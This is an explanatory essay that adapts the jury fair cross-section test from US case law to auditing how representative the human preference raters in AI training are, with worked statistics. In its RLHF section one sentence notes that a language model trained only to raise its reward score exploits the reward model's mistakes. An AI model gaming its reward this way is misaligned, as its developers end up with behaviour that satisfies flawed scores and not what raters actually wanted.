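# Testing AI preference-rating pools for representativeness with the jury fair cross-section test

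## How juries are drawn and how AI raters are recruited

US courts apply the fair cross-section test when a criminal defendant claims that the pool from which a jury was drawn left out part of the community. They ask whether the missing group is distinctive, whether the pool has too few of its members, and whether the court's selection process caused the shortfall. AI developers also recruit people to judge on behalf of many others. They pay raters to say which of a model's answers is better, then train the model on those judgments. With some adjustment, the same three questions can serve as an audit of who those raters are.

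### What a preference rating is

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two or more model outputs is better. Developers use these ratings to train models. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of scuffed paint, and the chatbot writes two answers. One explains in four sentences that landlords usually have to accept ordinary wear, and suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions. The other covers the same ground in a page and ends with advice to see a lawyer. One rater picks the short answer, but another who once lost a deposit might pick the long one.

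The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) explains in its chapter on preference data that the winning answer need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the alternative on the screen. Many developers let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but trained only on which answer won.

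Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning such choices into a change in the model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank different outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score.
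4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score higher.

Step 3 usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. In step 4, the developer usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a language model trained only to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

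The reward model also scores answers that no rater saw. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, the reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then scored new answers during a further round of training. A leaning among the raters can therefore affect far more answers than the ones they judged. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

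### How much training still rests on people

Post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, relies less on human ratings than it did in early 2023, when people mostly used the term to mean RLHF. Two substitutes have since come into use alongside those ratings.

The first is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale case. In it, a model picks the better of two answers using a principle from a written list. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference rating costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Developers also have AI judges grade answers against rubrics, which are checklists written for one particular prompt.

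Automatically checked rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the code, and gives a reward if the result is right. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained mainly this way, and its developers used reward models built on general preferences only in the final stage, to refine the result. For newer models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers also train specialist models, more than ten for DeepSeek V4 and nine for Kimi K3, and merge their skills into one model. Preference ratings are still used for what no program can check, mainly style, tone and what counts as a helpful answer.

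Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though professional workforces still generate datasets for the most popular ones. Companies treat human data as a competitive advantage, and some research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the bulk to AI judges. Human comparisons cost at least a hundred times as much as AI ones, so human raters probably supply a minority of all comparisons, weighted towards the difficult ones. This estimate is inferred from cost because no developer has published the figure.

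An audit of raters can examine only this human part, and even for that it lacks enough records. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them.

### From the community to the jury box

A court starts with its community, the people who live in the area it serves, and narrows that group in stages. Every federal court takes names from state voter lists. According to U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process*, courts add other sources, such as lists of licensed drivers, when voter lists alone would not give a representative cross-section. The court then draws names at random from these lists to fill a jury wheel, now an electronic file.

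Courts then differ in when they check whether people qualify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *How Prospective Jurors Are Selected* describes a one-step process in which the court draws names from the wheel and sends each person a summons with instructions to complete a qualification questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *GAMD Jury Process* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the court sends questionnaires first, puts the names of qualified people on a second wheel, and summons people only from that wheel. Most courts require jurors to be citizens aged at least 18 who live in the area and have a working knowledge of English, and they exclude people with certain criminal convictions.

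The people who report to court form the venire. The judge and lawyers question a group of them about the case and excuse some. The lawyers may also strike a limited number without giving a reason. Those who remain become the trial jury.

Rater recruitment looks more like procurement. A developer hires its own raters or contracts with a data vendor, and the two sides agree on detailed instructions. The vendor assigns people from its workforce and delivers ratings in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a small contract of about six weeks and $500,000, in which the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality. Some developers also show ordinary users of a product two answers and record which one they choose. Coyne lists decisions the developer must make, including what qualifications raters need, whether to pick them at random or to match the population, and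 whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers.

| Jury selection | Nearest step for AI raters |
|---|---|
| Community: residents of the area the court serves | Benchmark population: the people with whom an auditor compares the raters |
| Source list: voters, often drivers as well | A vendor's workforce, the developer's own hires, or a product's users |
| Jury wheel: names drawn at random from the lists | Workers whom the vendor sets aside for the project |
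| Summons and questionnaire | Invitation to the project, and screening for qualifications |
| Exemptions and excusals | Raters who drop out, and raters removed for low quality |
| Venire: the people who report to court | Rater pool: everyone whose ratings enter the training data |
| Trial jury | The one or few raters who judge a particular pair of answers |

One important difference is that courts draw names at random, while paid raters sign up for the work and the vendor chooses among them. The Northern District of California, for example, programs its system so that every name has a substantially equal chance of being drawn. The leading case on jury pools arose from an opt-in system that applied only to women.

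### Taylor v. Louisiana

In April 1972, Billy J. Taylor was about to stand trial for aggravated kidnapping in St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana. State law required women, but not men, to file a written declaration that they wished to serve before they could be selected for a jury. Women made up 53% of the people eligible for jury service in the judicial district, but at most 10% of the names on the parish's jury wheel. Over about eleven months, the parish drew 1,800 people to fill its venires. Only 12 of them (0.7%) were women, while a draw in proportion to the eligible population would have included about 950. Taylor's own venire of 175 people included no women.

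Taylor asked the trial court to discard the venire, and it refused. The jury convicted him, he received a death sentence, and the Supreme Court of Louisiana upheld the rule. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that the right to an impartial jury under the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution includes a jury drawn from a representative cross-section of the community. Louisiana's rule violated that right because in practice it removed half of the community. The Court declined to follow *Hoyt v. Florida* (1961), which had accepted a similar volunteer rule.

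Louisiana had conceded that its declaration rule caused the gap, and women were almost entirely absent, so the Court had little reason to set out separate elements for a defendant to prove.

### The three parts

*Taylor* often gets the credit for the three-part test as well. The summary printed at the head of the later case encourages the mistake, since it presents the three parts as *Taylor*'s own requirement. Chernoff (2012), in *Wrong About the Right*, keeps the two apart: the Court recognised the right in 1975 and stated the test in 1979. *Taylor* does contain the raw material, in a sentence forbidding courts to "systematically exclude distinctive groups" so that their pools are no longer reasonably representative. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), which struck down a rule excusing any woman who asked, pulled that sentence apart into three things a defendant must show:

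1. The missing group is a "distinctive" group in the community.
2. The group's share of the venires is "not fair and reasonable" given its numbers in the community.
3. The shortfall is due to "systematic exclusion" in the selection process, meaning that it is inherent in the process the court used.

A defendant who shows all three has made a prima facie case, and the burden then shifts to the state. The state can still win by proving that a fair cross-section would conflict with a significant state interest.

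In a fair cross-section case, the injury is the systematic lopsidedness of the venire, so a defendant does not have to prove that anyone meant to keep the group out. Intent does matter under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to discriminate. There, a lopsided venire is evidence of a discriminatory purpose, and the state can answer by showing that it had no such purpose. The equal protection rule is the older of the two. In *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the ban on excluding racial groups from venires to that clause.

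A jury system can systematically exclude a group without any official intending it, as happened in Connecticut because of a software fault. The National Center for State Courts' *A Primer on Fair Cross Section Jurisprudence* (2010) recounts that the system cut short the field for each person's city and read the eighth letter as a status code. The eighth letter of "Hartford" is "d", which the software read as "deceased", so it dropped every resident of the city with the state's largest concentration of Hispanic people.

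Judges confuse the two claims. Chernoff found that courts in at least ten federal circuits and nineteen states had rejected Sixth Amendment claims because the defendant had not proved discrimination, and that over a third of the relevant cases surveyed contained this error. An auditor of AI raters could easily make the same mistake by accepting a developer's good intentions as an answer to the charge that a pool is unrepresentative.

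Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Duren*, thought the distinction between the pool and the jury was a fiction. He argued that a male defendant loses nothing when women are missing if men and women are equally fit to serve, and that if women do bring something essential to a verdict, the Constitution should require them on the jury itself. He concluded that the majority was protecting the excluded women's right to serve. His argument does expose some vague language in the majority's cases about the "flavor" a missing group would have added. It has less force against a rule about pools, because a jury of twelve cannot include every group in a community, but a fair pool gives each group a chance to serve on every jury.

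The fair cross-section right applies only to the venire, the group from which jurors are chosen. An all-male jury drawn by chance from a fair venire doesn't violate it. A defendant can successfully challenge a skewed venire even if the final jury happens to include members of the underrepresented group. Similarly, if three men judge one pair of chatbot answers, that proves nothing about the rater pool.

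The person challenging a jury pool does not have to belong to the group missing from it. Louisiana argued that Taylor, as a man, could not object to the absence of women. The Court disagreed because the right at stake was his own right to a properly drawn jury. The Civil Jury Project, a program at New York University's law school, notes that a white defendant may also challenge the exclusion of Black jurors.

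The constitutional fair cross-section requirement does not bind AI developers. The Sixth Amendment protects criminal defendants, and even citizens left off a court's jury lists cannot invoke it. A 1968 federal statute extends a similar right to all litigants in federal courts, but it too covers only juries. A chatbot user who dislikes the answers has no claim under either law. Applied to raters, the test is an audit method. An auditor who establishes all three parts can say that the developer owes an explanation for the makeup of its rater pool, but cannot compel one.

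## Why a rater pool should be representative, and of whom

No law requires a developer to recruit raters from a cross-section of any population, so the case for doing so must rest on its benefits. Courts have given several reasons for drawing juries from a cross-section of the community, but some apply poorly to raters. The reason an auditor chooses also determines which population the pool should resemble. For example, the same group can be underrepresented among raters compared with a country's adults but overrepresented compared with the product's users.

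### What a cross-section does for a jury

In *Taylor*, the U.S. Supreme Court began with the jury's role as a check on power. A jury sets the common sense of the community against an overzealous or mistaken prosecutor, and offers an alternative to the "perhaps overconditioned or biased response of a judge". It can't do this if officials fill the pool only from special segments of the population. One of the older cases the Court relied on, *Glasser v. United States* (1942), involved an allegation that the only women picked for jury service belonged to a private organisation that had run pro-prosecution classes for prospective jurors. If that was true, the pool included women, but they were unlikely to act as a check on the prosecutor.

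The Court also argued, without giving figures, that people have more confidence in criminal justice when the community takes part in it. *Re-Justifying the Fair Cross Section Requirement* (Re, 2007) cites some later evidence, including a survey in Santa Cruz County, California, in which 67.3% of residents agreed that racially diverse juries reach fairer decisions than juries of a single race.

The last reason concerns potential jurors. The Court, quoting a 1946 dissent by Justice Felix Frankfurter, called sharing in the administration of justice "a phase of civic responsibility". On this view, a person whom officials never summon loses the chance to share in that responsibility, even if every defendant gets a fair trial.

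### Rehnquist's question

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Ballard v. United States* (1946) to explain what a defendant loses when one sex is scarce. In that case, it had reasoned that the two sexes are not interchangeable and that a jury without one of them lacks "a flavor, a distinct quality". Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Duren*, thought this was mysticism. In his view, equally fit men and women are "essentially fungible" as jurors. At oral argument, Duren's counsel had tried to describe the difference but could only call it "that indefinable something".

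Rehnquist raised other difficulties for the majority, which let states excuse doctors and lawyers even though they presumably bring a distinct quality of their own. He noted that Duren would have won his appeal even if all twelve of his jurors had been women. If the real victims were the women missing from the jury lists, he thought overturning a murder conviction that nobody called unfair was an irrational way to help them, because they could already ask a court to order the lists opened.

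The best reply had come seven years earlier, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Peters v. Kiff* (1972). A white man convicted of burglary in Georgia complained that the county had kept Black people off its juries. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that the missing jurors might not have voted as a bloc, but wrote that their absence still removed "varieties of human experience" whose range is "unknown and perhaps unknowable". Because nobody can work out which jury a lawful system would have produced, or what that jury would have decided, Marshall resolved the doubt against the state. Only two other justices joined his opinion, and Rehnquist, who also dissented in that case, later dismissed it as "mystical incantations".

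Marshall still has the stronger argument, because people who are equally fit to judge can notice different things. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, three philosophers who argue for more varied raters, recount that in primatology, explanations of primate hierarchies focused on males and neglected the active part females played until more women entered the field. The men could have overlooked this without being worse scientists.

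A developer can clear up much of the doubt that troubled Marshall. Although a court can't rerun Peters's trial with a different jury, a developer can show the same thousand pairs of answers to people from the missing group and count how often their choices differ from those of the existing raters. A developer who believes its raters are fungible therefore has less excuse than Georgia had for leaving the question open.

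Raters' choices usually all go into training one reward model, so the makeup of the whole pool directly affects that model. A court, by contrast, draws many separate juries from its pool, and each decides its own case. Rehnquist's complaint that the fair cross-section rule covers the pool but not the jury is therefore much weaker when applied to rater pools.

### An equal chance to take part

Re agrees with much of Rehnquist's criticism but would keep the rule on different grounds. Under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) and later cases, lawyers may not strike jurors because of their race or sex, since neither is a legitimate test of fitness to serve. Yet courts overturn convictions because a pool held too few people of one race or sex. Re also worries that a government that picks jurors for the outlook their group supposedly brings is moving toward managing verdicts and encourages jurors to see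 themselves as delegates of their group.

His alternative is to treat jury service like voting. An election can be legitimate even though the people who turn out never mirror the electorate, provided that everyone eligible had a fair opportunity to vote. A jury system is likewise legitimate if every eligible citizen has an equal opportunity to be called. A missing group is then evidence that the court has stopped summoning some people, perhaps without realising it. This also explains why defendants bring the claim, since citizens who are never summoned may not notice for decades, unlike voters who find the polling station locked.

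This ground is the hardest to apply to AI. Jurors take part in government, whereas raters do contract work for a company, and nobody has a right to that work. Re's argument would apply if a developer promised the public a say in how its model behaves. An auditor would then check who was invited as well as who accepted. An open call that reached every adult could pass on this ground even if turnout was lopsided, while a hand-picked panel could fail even if its demographics matched the public's.

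### What raters are there to do

Whether the other reasons carry over depends on what a developer wants from a rating. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can play and observes that developers seldom say which one they mean.

Raters may simply extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. A designer who disagrees with such a rating has no reason to keep it. A cross-section adds nothing in this case, and Coyne would expect the pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. But if the designers want the model to follow the community's view of harm, for example, they need raters who can report that view, and people who think like the designers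 may be bad at it.

Raters may also supply evidence. Some of this evidence concerns questions that have a correct answer regardless of what anyone thinks, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. The usual argument for asking a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the more accurate answer, a majority of three raters is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each rater instead has a 40% chance, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. A developer asking about doses therefore needs raters who know about medicines, and a perfect cross-section of people who don't could make the model worse.

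Background can still matter for factual questions. Condorcet's result assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, but people with similar lives may make the same mistakes. Coyne adds that the people exposed to a harm are often the only ones who can foresee it. A varied pool helps in that case, even if it isn't proportional to the population. For example, a developer who wants to know whether travel advice would strand wheelchair users should ask many of them, even though they are a small share of any population.

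Other evidence concerns what the public thinks. Whether a chatbot gives offence by repeating a crude word from a popular song depends on how people react. The developer is in effect running a poll, and pollsters normally sample groups in proportion to their share of the population. A few unusually perceptive people might judge the public mood better than a sample would, as Coyne allows, but the developer would first have to find them and show that they can.

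In the last role, raters have authority because of whom they represent, much as a legislature does, and the developer follows their choices even when it disagrees. One rater picked from a vendor's list has no such authority. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by their choices. The example given is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won and would let the public decide only whether the chatbot answers. Some readers will think this a bad question to put to a vote, since a majority could choose silence about something plainly true.

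| What the rater does | Coyne's example | Whom to recruit | Is a cross-section needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | No |
| Gives evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | People competent in the subject | No, though varied backgrounds can help |
| Gives evidence about public attitudes | Is it offensive to repeat these lyrics? | A sample of the public | Yes, as a rule |
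| Holds authority as a representative | Should the chatbot answer or decline? | A random or representative sample of the public | Yes |

*Taylor*'s reasons don't all apply to every role. Raters can check a developer's power only if they hold authority, because in the other roles the developer may override them or merely take note. The civic reason also applies only when raters hold authority. In either of the last two roles, a representative pool might raise public confidence, but only if the developer publishes who the raters are. Whether it would make people trust the chatbot more is a question for research.

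Most rating instructions don't specify what role raters should take. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a conscientious rater could take that to mean applying company policy, giving a personal opinion or applying society's standards. Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for each kind of question. If a developer has done this, an auditor should apply the cross-section test only to the ratings about public attitudes or authority. If all the ratings are in one dataset, the auditor has to start with the developer's public claims. A company that advertises its model as reflecting what people want has given its raters a role that requires them to be representative.

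### Where raters differ from jurors

Jurors are paid, as raters are, but Re notes that they get a fixed wage whatever they decide, and that the court discharges them right after the verdict with no special prospect of returning. A rater's next contract may depend on the last batch of ratings, so a rater who suspects that the client likes long answers has a reason to rate them higher.

Jurors also talk to one another. Where the law requires a unanimous verdict, a single juror who spots something can hold out and try to persuade the other eleven. The argument in *Ballard* was partly about the "subtle interplay" of influence between men and women in the same room. Raters typically judge alone and a program combines their choices, so a dissenting rater adds one data point but persuades nobody. The number of people from a group therefore matters more among raters than among jurors. Two women might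 change a jury's whole discussion but would supply only about 2% of the data in a pool of a hundred raters.

The largest difference between a jury and a rater pool is that a developer can overrule its raters. A judge can't set aside an acquittal because the jury got it wrong, but a developer can discard ratings, rewrite the instructions and collect new ratings. Coyne considers this flatly incompatible with authority. In Coyne's view, a company can't treat raters as the public's representatives while selecting them for agreement with its designers, coaching them with worked examples and overriding them when they stray. A company that claims its raters represent the public but manages them this way appears to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control. If the developer is free to ignore the ratings, an audit should credit a well-balanced pool only as a good survey.

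### Choosing the benchmark population

Courts have had to decide whom a jury pool should resemble, and their answer is useful for rater pools. In *Duren*, Missouri's highest court had objected that the census figures were six years old and might not match the county's voter registration list, from which officials drew the names. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a jury pool should be compared with the community, not with the list. Comparing a pool with the list it was drawn from would not reveal the list's defects, because the two would always match. The Court also accepted the old census figures, since nothing suggested that the share of women had changed much.

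Courts are flexible about how the community is measured. Taylor's figure of 53% women covered people eligible for jury service, while Duren's 54% covered all adults in the county. The Civil Jury Project notes that a challenger may use census data without working out who is eligible, or use the voting-age population instead, and may present evidence that the census undercounts a minority.

For a chatbot there are at least four candidates, and they suit different purposes.

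The product's users are the right comparison when the ratings are evidence about what users like, such as shorter answers. For wider questions, the user base has the same fault as Missouri's voter list. If older people stop using a chatbot because it serves them badly, a rater pool without older people will closely match the user base. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots. A pool that perfectly mirrored those users would leave out about half of US adults.

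A country's adults better represent public attitudes, because people who never use a chatbot can still be offended by what it writes. Re's argument also points to roughly this population, though jurors must be citizens. A practical advantage is that a census has already counted it.

Where raters hold authority, the people affected by the model are the natural group for the pool to represent, because representatives ought to represent those who live with their decisions. This group includes people who don't use chatbots, such as a tenant who may receive an eviction letter drafted by the landlord's chatbot. But no census counts the people a chatbot affects, and the developer and its critics can each define that group to suit themselves.

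When a company sells the same model everywhere, the world's adults become a possible population for the rater pool to represent. The jury is a poor guide here because each court draws local people for local cases, while a developer may train one model for a hundred countries. In *Taylor*, the Court remarked that a fair cross-section in one place may not be fair in another. Averaging the world's views on swearing, for example, would produce a standard that few people anywhere hold, so a developer who can adjust the model's answers by country should use each country's adults as a separate benchmark.

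For a general-purpose chatbot, the most defensible default benchmark is the adult population of each country where it is sold. The audit should also report how the pool compares with the product's users. An auditor who prefers another benchmark should name it before seeing the results. None of the four benchmarks is suitable when ratings are used as evidence about facts. In that case, the pool should be compared with people competent in the subject.

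### One pool against four populations

Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, all living in the United States, and 360 of them have no paid job apart from rating. They may be retired, studying, caring for someone or looking for work. Is 360 too few?

Published survey data give two of the benchmarks. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures collected in June 2025. Overall, 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The figure was 66.7% for people in work and 44.1% for people the article calls unemployed. If x is the share of adults without a job, the two groups have to average out to the total:

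66.7(1 − x) + 44.1x = 57

This gives x ≈ 0.43, so about 429 of every 1,000 adults have no job. They can't all be looking for work, so the "unemployed" here must include retired people and others outside the labour market. About 189 of the 429 live in a household that uses AI. Such households contain 570 of the 1,000 adults, so people without a job make up 189/570, or 33%, of the adults in them.

The other two benchmarks are assumptions made for the example. Suppose a benefits office uses the chatbot to draft letters to claimants, and 70% of those claimants have no job. Suppose also that 40% of the world's adults have no job.

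| Benchmark population | Share without a paid job | The pool's 36% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 43% | 7 points too few |
| Adults in US households that use AI | 33% | 3 points too many |
| Claimants who receive the letters | 70% (assumed) | 34 points too few |
| The world's adults | 40% (assumed) | 4 points too few |

The raters are the same in every row. A developer who wanted a good result would choose the second row and report a slight surplus.

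The fourth row makes the pool look more representative than it is, because it compares employment and ignores where people live. USAFacts equates 4.5% of respondents with 12 million people, which implies about 267 million US adults, or roughly 5% of the world's adults. If the benchmark is the whole world, the pool has no raters from the other 95%.

For some groups, it hardly matters whether the benchmark is users or adults. Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, reports for Pew that American men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, so women's share of users should be close to their share of adults. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that, among consumer users whose gender can be guessed from their names, over half have typically feminine names. But Park also found that men use chatbots more often, so an auditor who weighted users by how much they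 use the product would set a lower benchmark for women than one who counted each user equally. The pattern also varies by country. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that India still has a gender gap, though it is narrowing, and that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages.

User figures also go out of date far faster than census figures. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The Census Bureau's household figures were about ten months old when they came out in April 2026. The Supreme Court could accept a six-year-old count of women because the sex ratio of a Missouri county barely changes. As AI spreads, the adults in households that use it will become more like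 adults in general, and the 33% in the table will rise towards 43%. Once it passes 36%, the developer's small surplus will become a shortfall, even if the rater pool stays the same.

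## Which groups count as distinctive

Every pool lacks people of some kind. A pool of 1,000 raters might include no beekeepers, no retired sailors and nobody from Wyoming. Under the first part of the test, an absence matters only if the missing group is distinctive. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1986 that it had never tried to define "distinctive" precisely, so lower courts have developed their own criteria.

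### What courts look for

The Civil Jury Project quotes three factors from *State v. Price* (1980), a decision of North Carolina's highest court:

1. Some quality or attribute defines the group and limits who belongs to it.
2. Its members' attitudes, ideas or experiences are cohesive enough to set them apart.
3. Its members share an interest that other people may not represent.

Deaf raters would probably meet all three requirements for a distinctive group. Deafness defines the group, and its members have long experience of services that work only by telephone. A hearing rater may approve an answer that tells the user to phone a helpline. Left-handed people also share a defining attribute, but they have no obvious reason to judge a chatbot's answers differently from anyone else.

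In practice, courts count groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity as distinctive, and on rare occasions groups defined by religion or national origin. Asian, Jewish, Native American and gay people have counted in some cases, but courts differ. Young adults, people with less education and manual workers usually don't count. In *Barber v. Ponte* (1985), the federal appeals court in Boston refused to treat people aged 18 to 34 as a distinctive group. It worried that if age groups counted, so would Rotarians, Eagle Scouts and endless other groups.

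If a court refuses to recognize a group as distinctive, the challenge fails, however large the shortfall. Coriell (2015, *An (Un)Fair Cross Section*) cites research arguing that drawing jurors from voter lists can leave out young people and poor people. A court that rejects age as a category does not have to examine whether its own list left out young people.

Courts have a reason to be strict about which groups count as distinctive, because every group they add gives more defendants a way to overturn a conviction. An audit of raters can use a longer list than the courts do, because wrongly treating a group as distinctive leads only to some unnecessary measurement and perhaps some unnecessary recruitment.

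### Groups defined by an attitude

Ardia McCree faced a possible death sentence in Arkansas. Before the trial, the judge removed eight potential jurors who said they could never vote to impose it. The jury convicted McCree and chose life imprisonment. McCree argued that the judge had removed a distinctive group from the jury that decided his guilt.

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that removing jurors who could not set aside their opposition to the death penalty violates the fair cross-section rule. The Court held that the rule covers only the venire, the pool from which jurors are chosen. It added that these jurors were not a distinctive group anyway, because they shared only an attitude that would stop them from doing part of a juror's job. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, contrasted them with women and Black people, whom officials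 had kept off juries for reasons unrelated to their ability to serve. He also reasoned that opposition to the death penalty, unlike race or sex, is a view people can change.

This rule fits raters badly. Jurors are supposed to set aside their views on punishment when they decide guilt, a question that has a correct answer. But a preference rating usually is an attitude, and where raters supply evidence about public opinion, that attitude is what the developer wants to record. Suppose some raters believe that a chatbot should never give medical advice and always choose the answer that declines. A developer could remove them as unable to do the task, much as the Arkansas judge removed jurors. But whether chatbots should give medical advice is part of what the developer is asking, so removing these raters would exclude one of the answers.

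Part of the reasoning in *Lockhart* also applies to rating pools. A rater who refuses to read offensive text can't compare two offensive answers, so a developer may fairly leave that rater out of a project that requires such comparisons.

Evidence also suggests that values divide raters better than demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short description of a rater's values based on some of that person's past ratings. A second model then used the description to predict the rater's other ratings. The descriptions held more useful information than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was a survey of US political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. The researchers also grouped raters by their values. For one set of safety ratings,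 two such groups kept 60% of the useful information in raters' past ratings, and value groups outperformed the best demographic grouping of similar size.

Groups of this kind still pose two problems for an auditor. If people are grouped by how they rate, they will agree with one another by construction. Sorensen and colleagues avoided this by testing their groups on ratings they had held back. The second problem is that there is no census of values, so the group's share of the benchmark population may be unknown. An auditor can avoid both problems by asking raters a few questions from an existing national survey before they rate anything. The answers define the group, and the survey gives its share of the population.

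### Turning the factors into measurements

An auditor can apply the first *Price* factor using only a record of who each rater is. The other two factors are claims about how people judge, which the auditor can test using the ratings.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a method that compares agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary. It uses three quantities:

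- **In-group cohesion** = 1 − (how often members disagree with one another ÷ how often they would disagree by chance)
- **Cross-group cohesion** = the same calculation for pairs made up of one member and one outsider
- **Group association index** = in-group cohesion ÷ cross-group cohesion

Cohesion is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. An index of 1 means group members agree with one another as much as they do with outsiders, and an index above 1 means they agree with one another more.

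Suppose two older raters and two younger raters each judge the same ten pairs of answers. Each rater picks the first answer five times, so any two would disagree half the time if they chose at random. The two older raters disagree on 2 of the 10 pairs, which gives an in-group cohesion of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Matching each older rater with each younger one gives 40 comparisons, 16 of which are disagreements, so cross-group cohesion is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. The index for older raters is therefore 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the two younger raters disagree with each other on 4 of the 10 pairs, their index is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which means they agree with each other no more than they agree with the older raters.

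The index of 3 comes from only four raters, so it could be due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues test for this by shuffling the demographic labels among the raters many times and counting how often the shuffled groups score as high as the real one. There are only six ways to choose which two of the four raters are "older", so even the highest score would come up by chance one time in six. No result from a group this small could pass the usual 5% threshold.

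An auditor can assess the third factor, whether others already represent the group, by comparing majorities. The GRASP framework includes a version of this that measures how well groups' most popular choices match across items. If most older raters prefer a different answer from most other raters on 150 of 1,000 pairs, the rest of the pool misrepresents them on those 150.

A group missing from the pool has no ratings to compare, so the auditor has to recruit some of its members for the test.

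### What the ratings show

The best-known test data come from DICES, a set of safety ratings described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Its main part uses 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers across twelve combinations of race and age, and removed 19 for poor work. Each of the other 104 gave all 350 conversations a verdict of safe, unsafe or unsure. These are not preference ratings, which compare two answers, but few other datasets have so many identified people judging the same items.

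One conversation shows why race might matter. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

Across all 350 conversations, the divisions were much weaker. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant association for age or gender taken alone, and among racial groups only Latine raters stood out. More appeared when they combined race with gender:

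| Group in DICES | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All five indices differ from 1 by more than chance would usually produce, but only the index for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. That index is based on nine people, who chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

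The last two rows show a weakness in using cohesion as the criterion. White women and Asian women each agreed with outsiders more than with members of their own group, so neither group looks distinctive on the second *Price* factor. A low index isn't a reason to exclude them, though, because it may mean that the category combines several smaller groups with different views. A pool without Asian women, for example, would then lack all of those smaller groups.

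A very high index can also mislead, because it is a ratio. In a second dataset of 4,309 raters in 21 countries, people over 50 in the Chinese cultural sphere had an index of 2.2. Their in-group cohesion was only 0.137, lower than that of Latine raters in DICES. The index was high because their agreement with outsiders was close to zero, at 0.061. An auditor should publish both cohesion figures with the index.

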